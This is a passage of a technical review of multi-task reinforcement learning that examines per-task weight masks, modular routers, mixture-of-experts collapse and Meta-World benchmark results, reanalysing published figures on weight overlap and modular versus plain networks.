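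The cosine similarity between two tasks' gradients over the whole network can't show whether the tasks use the same weights. It is zero for gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which change different weights, and also for (1, 1) and (1, −1), which each change both weights.

When gradient conflict is measured also matters. If training has fully converged, the tasks' gradients on a shared weight must sum to zero, so with two tasks they are either equal and opposite or both zero. On a task-specific weight, the one task's gradient must be zero. Conflict that remains at the end of training is therefore a sign of sharing, even if conflict early in training encourages separation. A direct test would record each task's gradient on every weight throughout training, learn masks for the finished network, and check whether the weights with the most early conflict became task-specific.

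## Agents trained with a subnetwork for each task

Researchers can give each task its own mask and train the network with the masks in place, so that the agent uses and updates only the weights in the current task's mask. If two masks contain the same weight, that weight learns from both tasks. The overlap between masks shows how much sharing is compatible with good performance. If the training method uses the tasks' gradients to choose the masks, the overlap may also show which tasks benefit from the same weights. It doesn't show how a network trained without masks would store the same skills, because the training method chooses the masks.

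### Choosing 5% of the weights for each task

In 2024, Arnob, Ohib and colleagues, in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Discovering Neural Pathways*, trained agents in which each task uses only 5% of the network. They score every weight θ_q by its effect on the task's loss L:

$$S_q=\left|\theta_q\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_q}\right|$$

As in mask training, weight times gradient approximates how much the loss would change without the weight, but this score ignores the sign. A weight of 0.5 scores 0.02 whether its gradient is −0.04 or +0.04, although removing it would raise the loss in the first case and lower it in the second. The score thus measures how sensitive the task is to a weight, which makes sense for weights that still have to be trained. The mask keeps the 5% of weights with the highest scores in the whole network, so some layers can keep many more weights than others.

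For offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from recorded data, one round of scoring before training is enough. An agent that collects its own data has a harder problem, because its first episodes consist of random behaviour and say little about which weights a good policy will need. The method therefore revises the masks during a warm-up:

1. The agent plays an episode of each task and updates the weights in that task's current mask at every step.
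2. After the episode, the program scores all the weights on that episode's data and averages the result with the scores from the previous few episodes.
3. The 5% with the highest average scores become the task's new mask.
4. Once the agent's return on the task reaches a set threshold, the mask stays fixed and only the weights continue to change.

The warm-up has a large effect on return. In single-task tests on five HalfCheetah gaits, agents with masks chosen from random behaviour earned between 1% and 27% of the full network's return. With a warm-up and scores averaged over ten episodes, they earned between 83% and 99%.

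On Meta-World's MT10, each task's copy of the network started from identical weights and trained for 10,000 warm-up steps. The method then averaged the weights that appeared in several masks and trained a single network from the result. This network reached 77% success over ten seeds. A dense network, in which every task uses all the weights, reached 49%, PCGrad reached 72%, and CARE reached 84%. CARE also gives the agent written task descriptions encoded by a language model. The T3S agent of Yu and colleagues has since reached 95% on MT10 with fixed goals, although differences between versions of the benchmark make such comparisons unreliable.

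Some of the gain over the dense network may come from sparsity rather than from separating the tasks. Arnob and colleagues also trained subnetworks with 5% of the weights on single tasks, and these scored somewhat higher on average than full networks on all four robots tested. On HalfCheetah, the subnetworks' return was 9,028, compared with 8,568 for the full networks. Most of these differences are within the spread between runs, so any benefit from sparsity may be small. A useful control would be to train all ten tasks with one shared 5% mask and a task label.

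In the offline experiments, a shared trunk with separate output layers for each task was much simpler than a mask for each task and did nearly as well. With the algorithm BCQ, success on MT10 was 100% with masks, 95.9% with separate output layers and 81.5% with one shared network. With another algorithm, IQL, the rates were 97.3%, 96.5% and 79.1%. Separate output layers therefore provided 78% of the masks' improvement over the shared network with BCQ and 96% with IQL.

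### How far the subnetworks overlap

For each pair of tasks, Arnob and colleagues report the percentage of one task's active weights that the other also uses. All the masks are the same size, so this percentage equals IoMin, and two unrelated masks would share 5% of their active weights. The averages and ranges below are calculated from their tables for the offline agents.

| Tasks | BCQ | IQL |
|---|---:|---:|
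| HalfCheetah, five gaits | 44% (40–50%) | 37% (34–42%) |
| HalfCheetah, six running speeds | 54% (41–67%) | 53% (41–67%) |
| Four-legged robot, four movements | 43% (41–48%) | 40% (34–45%) |

The gaits are running forward, running backward, jumping on the spot, and jumping while running in either direction. The speeds range from 0.5 to 3.0 in steps of 0.5. The paper finds no relation between overlap and task similarity and argues that this disproves the view that multi-task learning depends on training related tasks together.

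Individual pairs of speeds seem to support the first claim. The largest overlap under both algorithms, 67%, is between speeds 0.5 and 1.5, while the neighbouring speeds 0.5 and 1.0 overlap by only 51% with BCQ and 47% with IQL. But the six speeds are clearly more alike than the five gaits, and with the same robot and algorithms they overlap more as a group, by 10 percentage points with BCQ and 16 with IQL.

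Subnetworks for closer speeds also tend to overlap more, though the trend is weak. With BCQ, overlap averages 57% for neighbouring speeds and falls to 48% for the two furthest apart. With IQL, it falls from 55% to 49%. Speed 1.0 obscures the trend because it overlaps less with every other speed than those speeds typically do with one another. Without it, the average overlap between neighbouring speeds rises to 62% with BCQ and 59% with IQL.

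Speed 1.0 is the outlier under both algorithms, and the correlation between the BCQ and IQL overlaps across the 15 pairs of speeds is about 0.88. The two networks have hidden layers of different sizes, so they can't have started from the same weights, but they learned from the same kind of recorded data. An agent trained to run at speed 1.0 may have found an unusual way of running. Overlap would then depend on how similar the recorded behaviours are, which need not match how similar the target speeds are.

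The gaits slightly support the same idea. Running forward and running backward overlap least under both algorithms (40% and 34%). Running backward shares more with jumping backward than with jumping forward, by 3 points under one algorithm and 7 under the other. The four-legged robot is an exception, since its forward and backward paces have the highest overlap of any pair with BCQ. Without a measure of variation between seeds, differences of a few points mean little. Still, "no relation" is too strong a conclusion. The tables also don't show whether training related tasks together helps.

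The tables also give the share of each task's active weights that no other task in the set uses. For running forward with BCQ, this share is 26%. Each mask keeps 5% of the network, so these weights make up 1.3% of the network, not the 0.13% stated in the paper.

### Ten masks in one policy network

For offline MT10 with IQL, Arnob and colleagues counted the policy network weights that are in at least one of the ten masks. The other rows in the table are calculated for comparison.

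| Case | Weights in at least one mask | Share of the network |
|---|---:|---:|
| No overlap between masks | 546,304 | 50% |
| Independent random masks | about 438,000 | 40% |
| Measured, average of ten seeds | 198,956 | 18% |
| All input and output weights in every mask, random masks elsewhere | about 145,000 | 13% |

Each of the 198,956 weights belongs to 2.7 masks on average. Only 5.5% of the active weights for the pushing task are exclusive to its mask. The tasks therefore share far more weights than they would if their masks were independent.

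However, the last row shows that this needn't involve any special sharing between the hidden layers. The network's 1,092,608 weights correspond exactly to 39 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,024 units and four outputs. The first and last layers together have 44,032 weights, or 4% of the total, so every mask could include all of them. The scoring also tends to favour small layers. In a network with ReLU units and no biases, the signed sum of weight times gradient is the same for every layer, so a layer with few weights usually has higher scores per weight. If all ten masks kept the whole first and last layers and chose the rest at random, they would cover even fewer weights than the measured number. Counting the overlap separately for each layer would show how much of it comes from the first and last layers.

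The weight count is also too low for the inputs to include a ten-way task label, so the mask determines which task the network performs. The weights that differ between masks must therefore select the task, as context inputs do in the reef agents, and they can be anywhere in the network.

### Overlap inherited from the starting weights

The score is subject to the bias toward overlap described earlier because it includes the weight's starting value, which is the same for every task. Suppose one weight starts at 0.30 and another at 0.01. If task A's gradients for these weights are 0.02 and 0.10, the scores are 0.006 and 0.001. If task B's gradients are 0.05 and 0.20, the scores are 0.015 and 0.002. Both tasks are more sensitive to a given change in the second weight, but both masks would select the first over the second because it started out larger.

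This effect can be large. If weights and gradients both follow normal distributions and the two tasks' gradients are unrelated, two 5% masks would share about 22% of their weights instead of 5%. The starting weights also affect the gradients. In an untrained network, random weights determine which hidden units are highly active, and a very active unit tends to produce large gradients on its outgoing weights in every task. Masks for unrelated tasks could therefore share more than 22% of their weights, which would explain a good part of the 34–67% overlap in the tables.

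Arnob and colleagues mention weight initialization as one factor behind the overlap but don't measure its effect. One way to measure it is to keep the starting weights, shuffle each task's gradients within each layer and choose the masks again. Initialization is a less likely explanation for why overlap is higher among speeds than among gaits, since it should affect both.

The offline masks show that a network can perform several tasks well even when the tasks share many of their weights. With BCQ, the network reproduced all six running speeds at about 100% of the expert's return, even though some pairs of speeds shared two thirds of their weights. Changing the other third was enough to change how fast the robot ran. Because the masks come from an untrained network, they don't show where a trained agent stores anything.

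The choice of weights in a mask is also partly arbitrary. After one warm-up, Arnob and colleagues collected three different sets of episodes, derived a mask from each and trained the three subnetworks separately. Their learning curves were similar. The masks overlapped heavily, so the experiment doesn't show that entirely different weights would have worked as well. But if the warm-up had ended on a different episode, some weights labelled task-specific might have been left out. When the researchers never fixed the mask, part of it kept changing throughout training and the results varied more between runs.

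### Hard and soft masks in Decision Transformers

A Decision Transformer treats offline reinforcement learning as sequence prediction. It predicts the next action in the recorded data from recent states, recent actions and the remaining return. Its training loss measures how well it imitates those actions, so its gradients are those of supervised learning, and evidence from it applies less directly to agents that learn by trial and error.

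Fan, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Aware Harmony Multi-Task Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe HarmoDT, which gives each task a mask that removes 20% of the weights. It builds on Prompt-DT, a Decision Transformer that identifies the task from a short demonstration placed before its input. The masks start out random. At regular intervals, the program computes a harmony score for each task i and each active weight j,

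$$H_{ij}=g_{ij}\,\bar g_j+\lambda F_{ij}$$

where g_ij is the task's gradient, ḡ_j is the average gradient over all tasks, and F_ij is a measure of the weight's importance to the task, based on the squared gradient. The first term is negative when the task's gradient conflicts with the average. The program removes the weights with the lowest scores from the task's mask and restores the same number of removed weights whose gradients now agree best with the average.

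The table gives success rates on MT50 with random goals, averaged over three seeds. The near-optimal data include expert behaviour, and the sub-optimal data include half as much of it.

| Network | Near-optimal data | Sub-optimal data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompt-DT, no masks | 69.3% | 48.4% |
| Fixed random masks | 75.4% | 53.8% |
| Learned masks (HarmoDT) | 82.2% | 57.2% |

Random masks, which don't depend on what the tasks have in common, gave about half of the improvement on the near-optimal data and 61% of it on the sub-optimal data. A better score after adding masks is therefore not evidence that the masks have found the parts each task needs.

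With 50 random masks that each keep 80% of the network's 1.47 million weights, each weight is used for 40 tasks on average. Only about 21 weights would be globally shared, meaning that they are in all 50 masks.

Even the learned masks probably stay mostly random. With the recommended settings, the masks are updated every 5,000 rounds, and each update exchanges at most 100 weights per task, or 50 on average over the schedule. If training lasts a million rounds, as it did in the paper's comparison of model sizes, each task exchanges at most about 10,000 of its 294,000 removed weights, or 3%. Yet this change accounts for the rise from 75.4% to 82.2%.

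Fan and colleagues used t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to compare the masks for 30 tasks. The mask for "push" was close to the one for "push-back" and far from the one for picking up an object and placing it behind a wall. This suggests that related tasks had exchanged similar weights. But t-SNE doesn't preserve distances reliably, so the overlaps between the masks themselves would be stronger evidence.

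Tests on new tasks give more direct evidence about reuse. For running tasks with unseen speeds or directions, Fan and colleagues built a mask that kept only the weights found in the masks of more than a set number of training tasks. The average return was 396.8, compared with 362.1 for Prompt-DT. Weights that many tasks use may therefore be useful for a new one. A random mask of the same size would have been a helpful control, given how well random masks did on MT50.

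Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Conflict-Resolution Decision Transformer for Offline Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, found that hard masks can remove weights that a task needs. On 15 Meta-World tasks, about 1,550 of the weights that hard masks had removed because of conflict were among the 30% most important. That would be about 0.1% of the weights in a network the size of HarmoDT. Restoring them raised average success by 4.45%. Two tasks can therefore depend on the same weight even when training on them would change it in conflicting ways, and giving one task exclusive use of that weight harms the other.

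Their alternative, SoCo-DT, replaces the zeros for conflicting weights with values between 0 and 1 that rise with the weight's importance to the task. These values only scale the updates to a weight. When the network computes an action, it uses only weights whose mask value is exactly 1. Taken literally, this means that training on a task can keep updating a weight the task doesn't currently use, so that the weight is better suited to the task if the mask later restores it.

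On 30 tasks with near-optimal data, SoCo-DT reached 86.3% success, and a version with hard masks reached 72.0%. These results don't cleanly compare soft and hard masks, because HarmoDT also uses hard masks and Wang and colleagues measured 81.6% success for it on 30 tasks. The hard-mask version of SoCo-DT probably did worse than HarmoDT because SoCo-DT's other components work well only with soft masks. One of these components lets the number of masked weights vary between tasks. In an unmasked network, 40–45% of the weights were in conflict for tasks such as basketball, so removing 20% of the weights for every task may be too little for some and too much for others.

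### Masks on features

Masks can also apply to the outputs of units instead of to weights. The T3S agent of Yu and colleagues multiplies its shared features by numbers between 0 and 1. A small mask generator computes these numbers from features of the current state, and a separate network produces the generator's weights from the one-hot task label. All the parts train together. Because the mask depends on the state as well as the task, it can change during an episode.

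On MT10 with fixed goals, a network with separate output layers and the same schedule for choosing training tasks reached 73%. Adding the feature masks raised this to 95% over three seeds. On MT50 with random goals, T3S reached 65%, slightly below the 67% of CAGrad, which adjusts conflicting gradients and uses no masks.

A task's mask shows only how much that task uses each feature. Yu and colleagues, however, interpret a mask value near 1 as a feature shared by all tasks and a value near 0 as a task-specific one. A feature with a value of 1 for opening windows is task-specific if its value is 0 for every other task, and shared if its value is also 1 for the others.

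In a t-SNE plot comparing masks across tasks, the masks for opening a window were close to those for closing one, and the masks for inserting a peg were close to those for picking up and placing an object. This could mean that similar tasks reuse similar features. It could also follow from the design, since the masks depend on the state, and a robot arm in front of a window produces similar states whether the task is to open or close it. Giving the network the same states with different task labels would separate the two explanations.

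### Masks over a network that never changes

In lifelong learning, an agent meets tasks over time and must keep old skills while learning new ones. One solution is to never change the weights and to learn only a mask for each task. This resembles the masking of trained networks, except that the mask has to create the skill. Two tasks can use the same weight without interference because training on either one doesn't change it. Overlap between such masks therefore wouldn't show that a weight had learned something useful to both tasks.

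Nath, Peridis and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems*, used these masks to pass skills between agents. Each agent learns one task, and all of them have identical frozen networks, so a mask learned by one works in any other. Before it is cut down to zeros and ones, a mask consists of a real-valued score for each weight. An agent combines its own scores φ with those it receives, φ₁ to φ_K:

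$$m=g\Big(\beta\phi+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\phi_k\Big)$$

where g turns positive values into 1 and all others into 0. The agent trains its own scores and the β values, which add up to 1 and measure how much it relies on each source.

In one benchmark, agents had to find their way through trees of images. The 28 tasks formed four unrelated groups, each with seven levels of difficulty. The β values were highest between similar tasks, partly because agents requested masks only from tasks whose data resembled their own and whose agents were doing better. The effect of removing the similarity rule is better evidence that masks from similar tasks helped most. The total return was 26.0 with the rule, 20.1 without it and 9.6 when agents exchanged nothing. Agents on their own failed 18 of the 28 tasks on average, while agents that exchanged masks failed two. Skills learned on short trees evidently helped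 with longer ones.

Reuse contributed less in MiniGrid. On 14 tasks about crossing a room with walls or lava, the agents earned a total return of 11.67 with exchange and 10.78 without it, though exchange got them to 75% of the maximum in 119 rounds of training instead of 291. Most of their advantage over multi-task networks came from using separate masks, since the best of four networks that trained shared weights on all the tasks earned only 8.83. However, that network reached half of the maximum return in 24 rounds, while the agents without exchange took 87.

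### Small additions to a shared policy

Another way to protect a shared network is to freeze it and add a few new weights for each task. Lyngset, Raanaas and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a policy to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. They then adapted it to six other Meta-World tasks, one at a time. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a layer with weights W computes

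$$h=Wx+BAx$$

where W stays frozen and only the small matrices A and B are trained. The rank r is the number of rows in A and of columns in B. For a layer that connects 400 units to 400 others, full retraining changes 160,000 weights, whereas an addition of rank 1 has only 800. Across the policy network and the network that estimates future reward, a rank-1 addition had 4,082 trainable numbers, compared with 675,609 for full retraining.

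Rank 1 was enough for hammering, pressing a button, and opening a drawer or a window, although training usually took somewhat longer. Playing basketball and unplugging a peg needed ranks of about 2 to 8. Overall, Lyngset and colleagues found no significant difference in success between LoRA and full retraining. The adapted policies learned to open the drawer reliably, a task the same algorithm struggled to learn from scratch.

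This suggests that the tasks have a lot in common and that a small adjustment can turn one skill into another. But the shared part has to contain the right skill, since LoRA struggled when the base policy hadn't learned to use the gripper. The experiment doesn't show that an agent trained on all seven tasks at once would develop the same division between a shared part and small additions.

Counting the weights that differ between tasks can also overstate how much a low-rank addition changes the network. The product BA has an entry for every connection in the layer, so even a rank-1 addition to W can change all 160,000 weights. Almost every weight would then differ between tasks, even though 800 numbers describe the whole difference. A mask, by contrast, can describe a difference only by listing the individual weights that a task keeps or drops.

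## Agents built from modules with a learned router

In some agents, the designer divides the network in advance into modules (blocks of weights), and a second network, the router, learns how much each task uses each module. Researchers can see which modules a task uses from the router's outputs, without searching for a per-task mask over individual weights. However, those outputs don't show whether the modules do different things.

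### Soft modularization

In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Soft Modularization*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2020) built a SAC agent whose policy network consists of layers of modules. The larger of the two versions has four layers with four modules each. Each module can feed every module in the next layer, and a router sets the strength of each connection. The Q-network has the same structure but its own weights.

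A small network first turns the state s into a list of features f(s), and another layer turns the one-hot task label z into a list h(z) of the same length. The router multiplies the two lists entry by entry and computes a score for each connection between the first two layers:

$$p^{1}=W_d^{1}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f(s)\odot h(z)\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For module i in the next layer, a softmax turns the scores of the n incoming connections into shares that add up to 1, and the module receives a weighted sum:

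$$\hat p^{\,l}_{ij}=\frac{\exp(p^{l}_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp(p^{l}_{ik})},\qquad g_i^{\,l+1}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat p^{\,l}_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_j^{l}g_j^{l}\big)$$

Here g_j is the input to module j and W_j its weights. With two modules and scores of 2.2 and 0, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. For later layers, the router also uses the scores of the layer before:

$$p^{l+1}=W_d^{l}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_u^{l}p^{l}\odot f(s)\odot h(z)\big)$$

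The outputs of the last layer's modules add up to the mean and spread of the action.

A softmax share is never exactly zero, so every task uses every module at least a little, though the amount can differ between tasks. Yang and colleagues plotted the routes and found pairs of different tasks with similar connections. They also used t-SNE to map all 48 connection shares. Each task formed its own cluster, and the clusters for opening and closing a drawer were close together.

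The separate clusters are weak evidence of specialisation, because the task label can affect the action only through the router. If two tasks need different actions in the same state, their routes must differ, whatever the modules do. t-SNE can also show clear clusters when differences are small but consistent, such as a share of 0.26 in one task and 0.24 in another.

The smaller version, with two layers of two modules, has four connection shares, only two of which can vary freely. It still succeeded 59.5% of the time on MT50 with fixed goals, compared with 60.0% for the larger version, so the fifty tasks evidently don't need elaborate routing.

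Yang and colleagues also tested hard routing, in which each task uses exactly one module per layer. This is much closer to giving tasks separate parts, and it scored 22.9% on the same tasks, compared with 31.4% for one ordinary network. They attribute the lower score to the noise that discrete choices add to training. Their hard router also ignored the state, so the comparison doesn't show that separate modules are bad in themselves.

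### Weights composed from shared sets

In *PaCo* (2022), Sun, Zhang and colleagues mix weights instead of outputs. The agent learns K complete sets of weights, φ₁ to φ_K, and each task τ has K mixing numbers of its own:

$$\theta_\tau=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{\tau k}\,\phi_k$$

Suppose a connection has a weight of 0.4 in the first shared set and −0.2 in the second. A task with mixing numbers (1, 0.5) gives it a weight of 0.3, and a task with (0.5, 1) gives it a weight of 0. Training on a task updates the shared sets and that task's own mixing numbers, but not those of other tasks. With five sets and ten tasks, there are just 50 mixing numbers.

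The formula covers both fully shared weights and fully separate networks. With one set, all tasks have the same weights. If each task's mixing numbers are one-hot and no two tasks use the same set, each task has a separate network. Sun and colleagues trained an agent with two sets on reaching, pushing and inserting a peg. It succeeded almost every time, and the tasks used both sets in different proportions. On MT10, the mixing numbers for opening a window were close to those for closing one, while those for reaching differed from both.

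Mixing numbers are hard to interpret, though, because the same agent has many equivalent descriptions. If we replace the parameter sets φ₁ and φ₂ with their sum and their difference and adjust the mixing numbers to match, every task's network stays the same. With as many sets as tasks, we can usually rewrite the agent so that each task has its own set. Having fewer sets than tasks forces real sharing, because ten networks, for example, must then be blends of five sets.

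On MT10 with random goals, success was 74.4% with three sets of weights, 85.4% with five and 81.0% with eight. The best result, 88.9%, came from ten sets and mixing numbers that started one-hot, so the tasks shared no weights at the start of training. That agent also had twice as many weights as the one with five sets, and the difference in their success rates is within the spread between runs.

### The attentive multi-task agent

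Soft modularization routes between layers. *Not All Tasks Are Equally Difficult* (2023) distinguishes this from routing between whole networks, as in a mixture of experts, whose experts are parallel subnetworks. Bräm, Brunner and colleagues (2019), in *Attentive Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent of this kind:

$$\pi(a|s,\tau)=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_\tau\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i(s,\tau)\,\pi_i(a|s)+b_\tau\Big)$$

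Each subnetwork i outputs a policy π_i without receiving the task as input. An attention network, which does receive the task, sets the weights w_i. Each task has its own small final layer (W_τ, b_τ), and all subnetworks share the first image-processing layers.

Bräm and colleagues tracked the average attention weights in two experiments, each with eight tasks and three subnetworks. In the first, four grid-world tasks rewarded the agent for collecting some objects and penalised it for collecting others, and four tasks that looked the same had these rewards swapped. The two groups tended to use different subnetworks, but with some overlap. Bräm and colleagues point out that both groups still require the agent to stay on the board and find the target. The third subnetwork was almost unused.

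The second experiment combined four grid-world tasks with four versions of connect-four and connect-five. The board games used one subnetwork almost exclusively. The grid-world tasks mostly used a second, though they also used the board games' subnetwork. The third was again hardly used.

This is fairly good evidence that a router can learn from reward alone to separate tasks, but it is an easy case because the two kinds of game have different rules and actions. The weights show how much each subnetwork's output counts, but removing a subnetwork would be a useful check on whether a task needs it.

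Good performance alone doesn't show that an agent's subnetworks have specialised. In one experiment, Bräm and colleagues reversed the controls in three of six grid-world tasks, and their agent learned all six faster than two other designs. Specialised subnetworks could explain this, but so could final layers that swapped left with right. Bräm and colleagues suspect a mixture of both.

### Collapse onto a few experts

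Bräm and colleagues take the idle subnetwork as a sign that the agent needed only two. In larger mixtures, researchers usually treat idle experts as a failure, called router collapse. An expert that the router doesn't choose gets no training, which makes the router less likely to choose it later.

*VER* (2025) reports that the router in a robot policy settles on a few experts early because it is small and learns faster than the large policy network that uses its output. The random seed mostly determines which ones, so you can learn little about a task from the experts it uses. Allowing more experts early in training and reducing the number later made the router's choices more consistent.

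Another remedy is a penalty for uneven use of the experts. The world model of Zhang and colleagues uses one, but such a penalty also pushes tasks toward different experts when they might do better sharing them. The router's weights in this model select experts without scaling their outputs, so the router seems to get no direct signal from the prediction error about which expert suits a task. If so, tasks using different experts would be weak evidence of what the tasks need.

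*Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that language-model agents needed both a balance penalty and a diversity penalty, and that removing either caused a collapse. With four experts, the agents succeeded on 93.8% of household tasks in a text-based simulator. With six, the success rate fell to 85.9%, below the 88.3% for a single shared expert, because each expert received too little data.

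Penalties can also hurt performance when there are too few experts. In *Keeping Jerk in Check* (2026), a robot that crosses several kinds of terrain kept 89.4% of its success rate when the researchers cut the number of experts from six to four and retuned the penalties. With two experts, it kept at most 22.4% under any setting they tried, which was worse than a single policy.

Which tasks use similar experts can also depend on how many experts the router activates for each input. *MHWA* (2026) compared how often six video games activated each expert in one model. With two experts per input, Assault and Phoenix had the most similar usage, but with one expert per input, different games had similar usage. The overall score with four experts barely changed (0.564 with two active and 0.542 with one).

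Balanced routing doesn't guarantee that the experts differ. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a study of supervised classifiers, restored balanced use after a collapse, but accuracy rose only from 66.5% to 67.8%, well within the noise. The paper attributes this to the experts doing much the same with their inputs, even though the router separated them. The study had six seeds, so it can't rule out a gain of a few points. In an agent, one could test whether routing matters by running one task with another task's routing weights. If the return hardly falls, the difference in routing doesn't matter much.

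Separation is much cleaner when the designers impose it. *Train Together or Merge Later?* (2026) trains a separate expert for each robot task and uses a selector to choose among them. On the RoboCasa365 tasks, the selector picked more than one expert in only 1.4% of episodes and nearly always picked the right one. On LIBERO-10, it sometimes confused tasks that involve the same objects. These results measure how well the selector recognises tasks, since the experts were separate from the start.

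### Policies gated by language

*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Language-Encoded Gated Policy Networks* (Arora, 2025) introduces LEXPOL, an agent whose router receives a written description of the task instead of a label. A language model encodes the description, and a gate uses the encoding to weight six policies on MT10 or ten on MT50. LEXPOL reached 86% on MT10 and 64% on MT50. CARE, which uses descriptions to mix state encoders instead of policies, reached 82% and 56%, but the differences between the two agents were not statistically significant.

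Arora tested the gate only in a T-shaped maze with a red goal at one end and a blue goal at the other. With two frozen policies, one per goal, the agent learned to visit the red goal and then the blue one. When all parts trained together, the two learned policies resembled the two that Arora had trained separately. This suggests that modules can learn to match skills without being assigned to them, at least with two goals and two policies.

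The paper describes a gate that receives only the text, so the weights it assigns to the policies can't change during an episode. But visiting two goals in order requires switching between policies. Either the gate had another input or the plots of policy use measure something other than these weights.

### Whether modular agents win because they are larger

In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean and colleagues widened a plain SAC agent with three hidden layers and a separate output layer for each task, while giving it no more weights than each modular design. They ran each experiment with ten seeds.

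In their own runs, PaCo reached 73.6% on MT10 and 58.9% on MT50. MOORE, a mixture of experts that forces the experts' features to be orthogonal, reached 83.2% and 72.0%. Soft modularization reached 71.4% on MT10 with an older reward function. Plain networks of the same size matched or outperformed all three designs.

Widening the networks further still helped, with diminishing returns. A network 400 units wide has 320,000 weights between its hidden layers, compared with 2.1 million at 1,024 units and 33.6 million at 4,096. Size mattered most in the Q-networks. With Q-networks 1,024 units wide, shrinking the policy network to 400 or even 200 units made little difference, but shrinking the Q-networks instead reduced success substantially. Sun and colleagues' results fit this. Composing only the policy network's weights gave 73.3% on MT10, while composing the Q-networks' weights as well gave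 85.4%.

The plain agent doesn't share all its weights, because each task has its own output layer. On MT50, with eight outputs per task, these layers hold about 31% of the policy network's weights at a width of 400 but under 5% at 4,096. Widening the network therefore makes it less modular by this measure, yet still improves performance.

In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025), Nauman, Cygan and colleagues trained agents with Q-networks of up to a billion parameters on benchmarks that together contain 283 tasks, using only learned embeddings to tell the tasks apart. On nine humanoid walking tasks, the embeddings worked better than separate output layers at every size tested, and gradient conflicts became rarer as the networks grew. Ordinary Q-networks got worse as they grew, so the large ones needed normalisation, shortcut connections between layers and a different loss.

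### The case for modules

The best evidence that size alone doesn't explain soft modularization's advantage on Meta-World comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested plain networks of different sizes on MT50 with fixed goals. A plain network with separate output layers rose from 35.5% to 50.7% when they made it deeper and wider, then stopped improving. Soft modularization reached 60.0% with less than a third as many weights, so enlarging the plain network closed about 62% of the original gap. However, the experiment used three seeds and the older rewards, and the modular agent also had a scheme for balancing the tasks' losses. Removing that scheme hurt the modular agent in another experiment, while adding it to the plain one made little difference.

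McLean and colleagues also left out the modular designs' extra training techniques to isolate the architecture. For PaCo, this removes a benefit of being modular. When one task's loss explodes, PaCo can pause that task and reset its mixing numbers without changing those of the other tasks, while a network that shares everything has no equivalent part to reset. In Sun and colleagues' tests, pausing and resetting tasks this way raised the success rate from 71.6% to 85.4%.

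Modules may also matter more when there are many tasks. Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer*, trained Decision Transformers on recorded data from 160 tasks in three benchmarks. Plain models stopped improving at about 20 million parameters, so the team trained a shared model, froze it, trained each expert on its own group of tasks, and trained the router last.

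| Model for 160 tasks | Parameters | Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompt-DT, all weights shared | 173 million | 71.7 |
| HarmoDT, a mask for each task | 173 million | 72.8 |
| Experts, random groups of tasks | 174 million | 76.7 |
| Experts, groups chosen by gradients | 174 million | 78.2 |
| Experts, all parts trained together | not listed | 71.9 |

Size can't explain the advantage here. The gain came from assigning tasks to the experts and training them separately, since the last row shows that having experts didn't help by itself. Grouping tasks at random gave over three quarters of the improvement over Prompt-DT, so it mattered more that each expert had few tasks than which tasks they were. The router didn't preserve the division perfectly, and with many experts, picking each task's own expert by hand worked better than using the router.

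*TeNet* (2026) found something similar on MT10 and MT50. Enlarging Prompt-DT barely helped, while adding a network that generates weights for each task helped a lot. Both studies use offline data and an imitation loss. They are good evidence that task-specific weights can help models trained this way, but Nauman and colleagues' results suggest that a better-designed shared network might also overcome the limit.

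### Where Meta-World results stand

Much of the earlier evidence favoring one modular design over another came from comparing scores obtained with two different reward functions. The older function gives up to about 1,200 per step for picking up and placing an object, while the newer one gives between 0 and 10 on every task. In *Meta-World+*, McLean and colleagues retested three designs with both functions.

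| Tasks and score | Soft modularization | PaCo | MOORE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MT10, as published | 71.8% | 85.4% | 88.7% |
| MT10, retested with older rewards | 71.4% | 26.2% | 61.4% |
| MT10, retested with newer rewards | 84.9% | 73.6% | 83.2% |
| MT50, as published | 61.0% | 57.3% | 72.9% |
| MT50, retested with older rewards | 60.6% | 18.6% | 61.2% |
| MT50, retested with newer rewards | 65.8% | 58.4% | 65.3% |

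The published score for soft modularization used the older rewards, while the scores for the other two methods used the newer ones. Soft modularization appeared to be the weakest of the three on MT10, but it is the strongest when all three use the same rewards. PaCo's drop from 85.4% to 73.6% is probably due to the missing resets. PCGrad, which has no modules, was the other top method on MT10. The retests aren't fully consistent either, since MOORE scored 65.3% on MT50 but 72.0% in the same group's scaling study.

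Recent MT50 scores come from quite different kinds of training:

| Agent | Learns from | MT50 success | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
| T3S, feature masks | reward | 65% | Yu and colleagues |
| LEXPOL | reward and task descriptions | 64% | Arora |
| LEXPOL combined with CARE | reward and task descriptions | 68% | Arora |

Offline agents score higher. *DaCe-DT* (2026) reports 88.4% on MT50 from a single seed, using near-optimal recorded data. *MorphAct* (2026) reports 63–67% for large robot models that take images and instructions, but it averages over four difficulty groups instead of tasks. Zhang and colleagues' image-based world model reached 74.5% on Meta-World within 300,000 steps.

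Agents that learn MT50 from reward now score between about 64% and 72% with routed modules, feature masks or mixtures of experts. Plain networks of matched size do at least as well as the modular designs McLean and colleagues tested. Arora's scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best point in training instead of the end. The differences between designs are so small that a Meta-World score is poor evidence about how an agent divides its tasks.

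## Modules organised by skill rather than by task

A network could have modules for skills rather than for tasks. One group of units might control movement left and right and another movement up and down, and an agent would need both whether it was looking for crabs or shells. Its tasks would then share nearly all their weights, even though the network had clearly separate parts.

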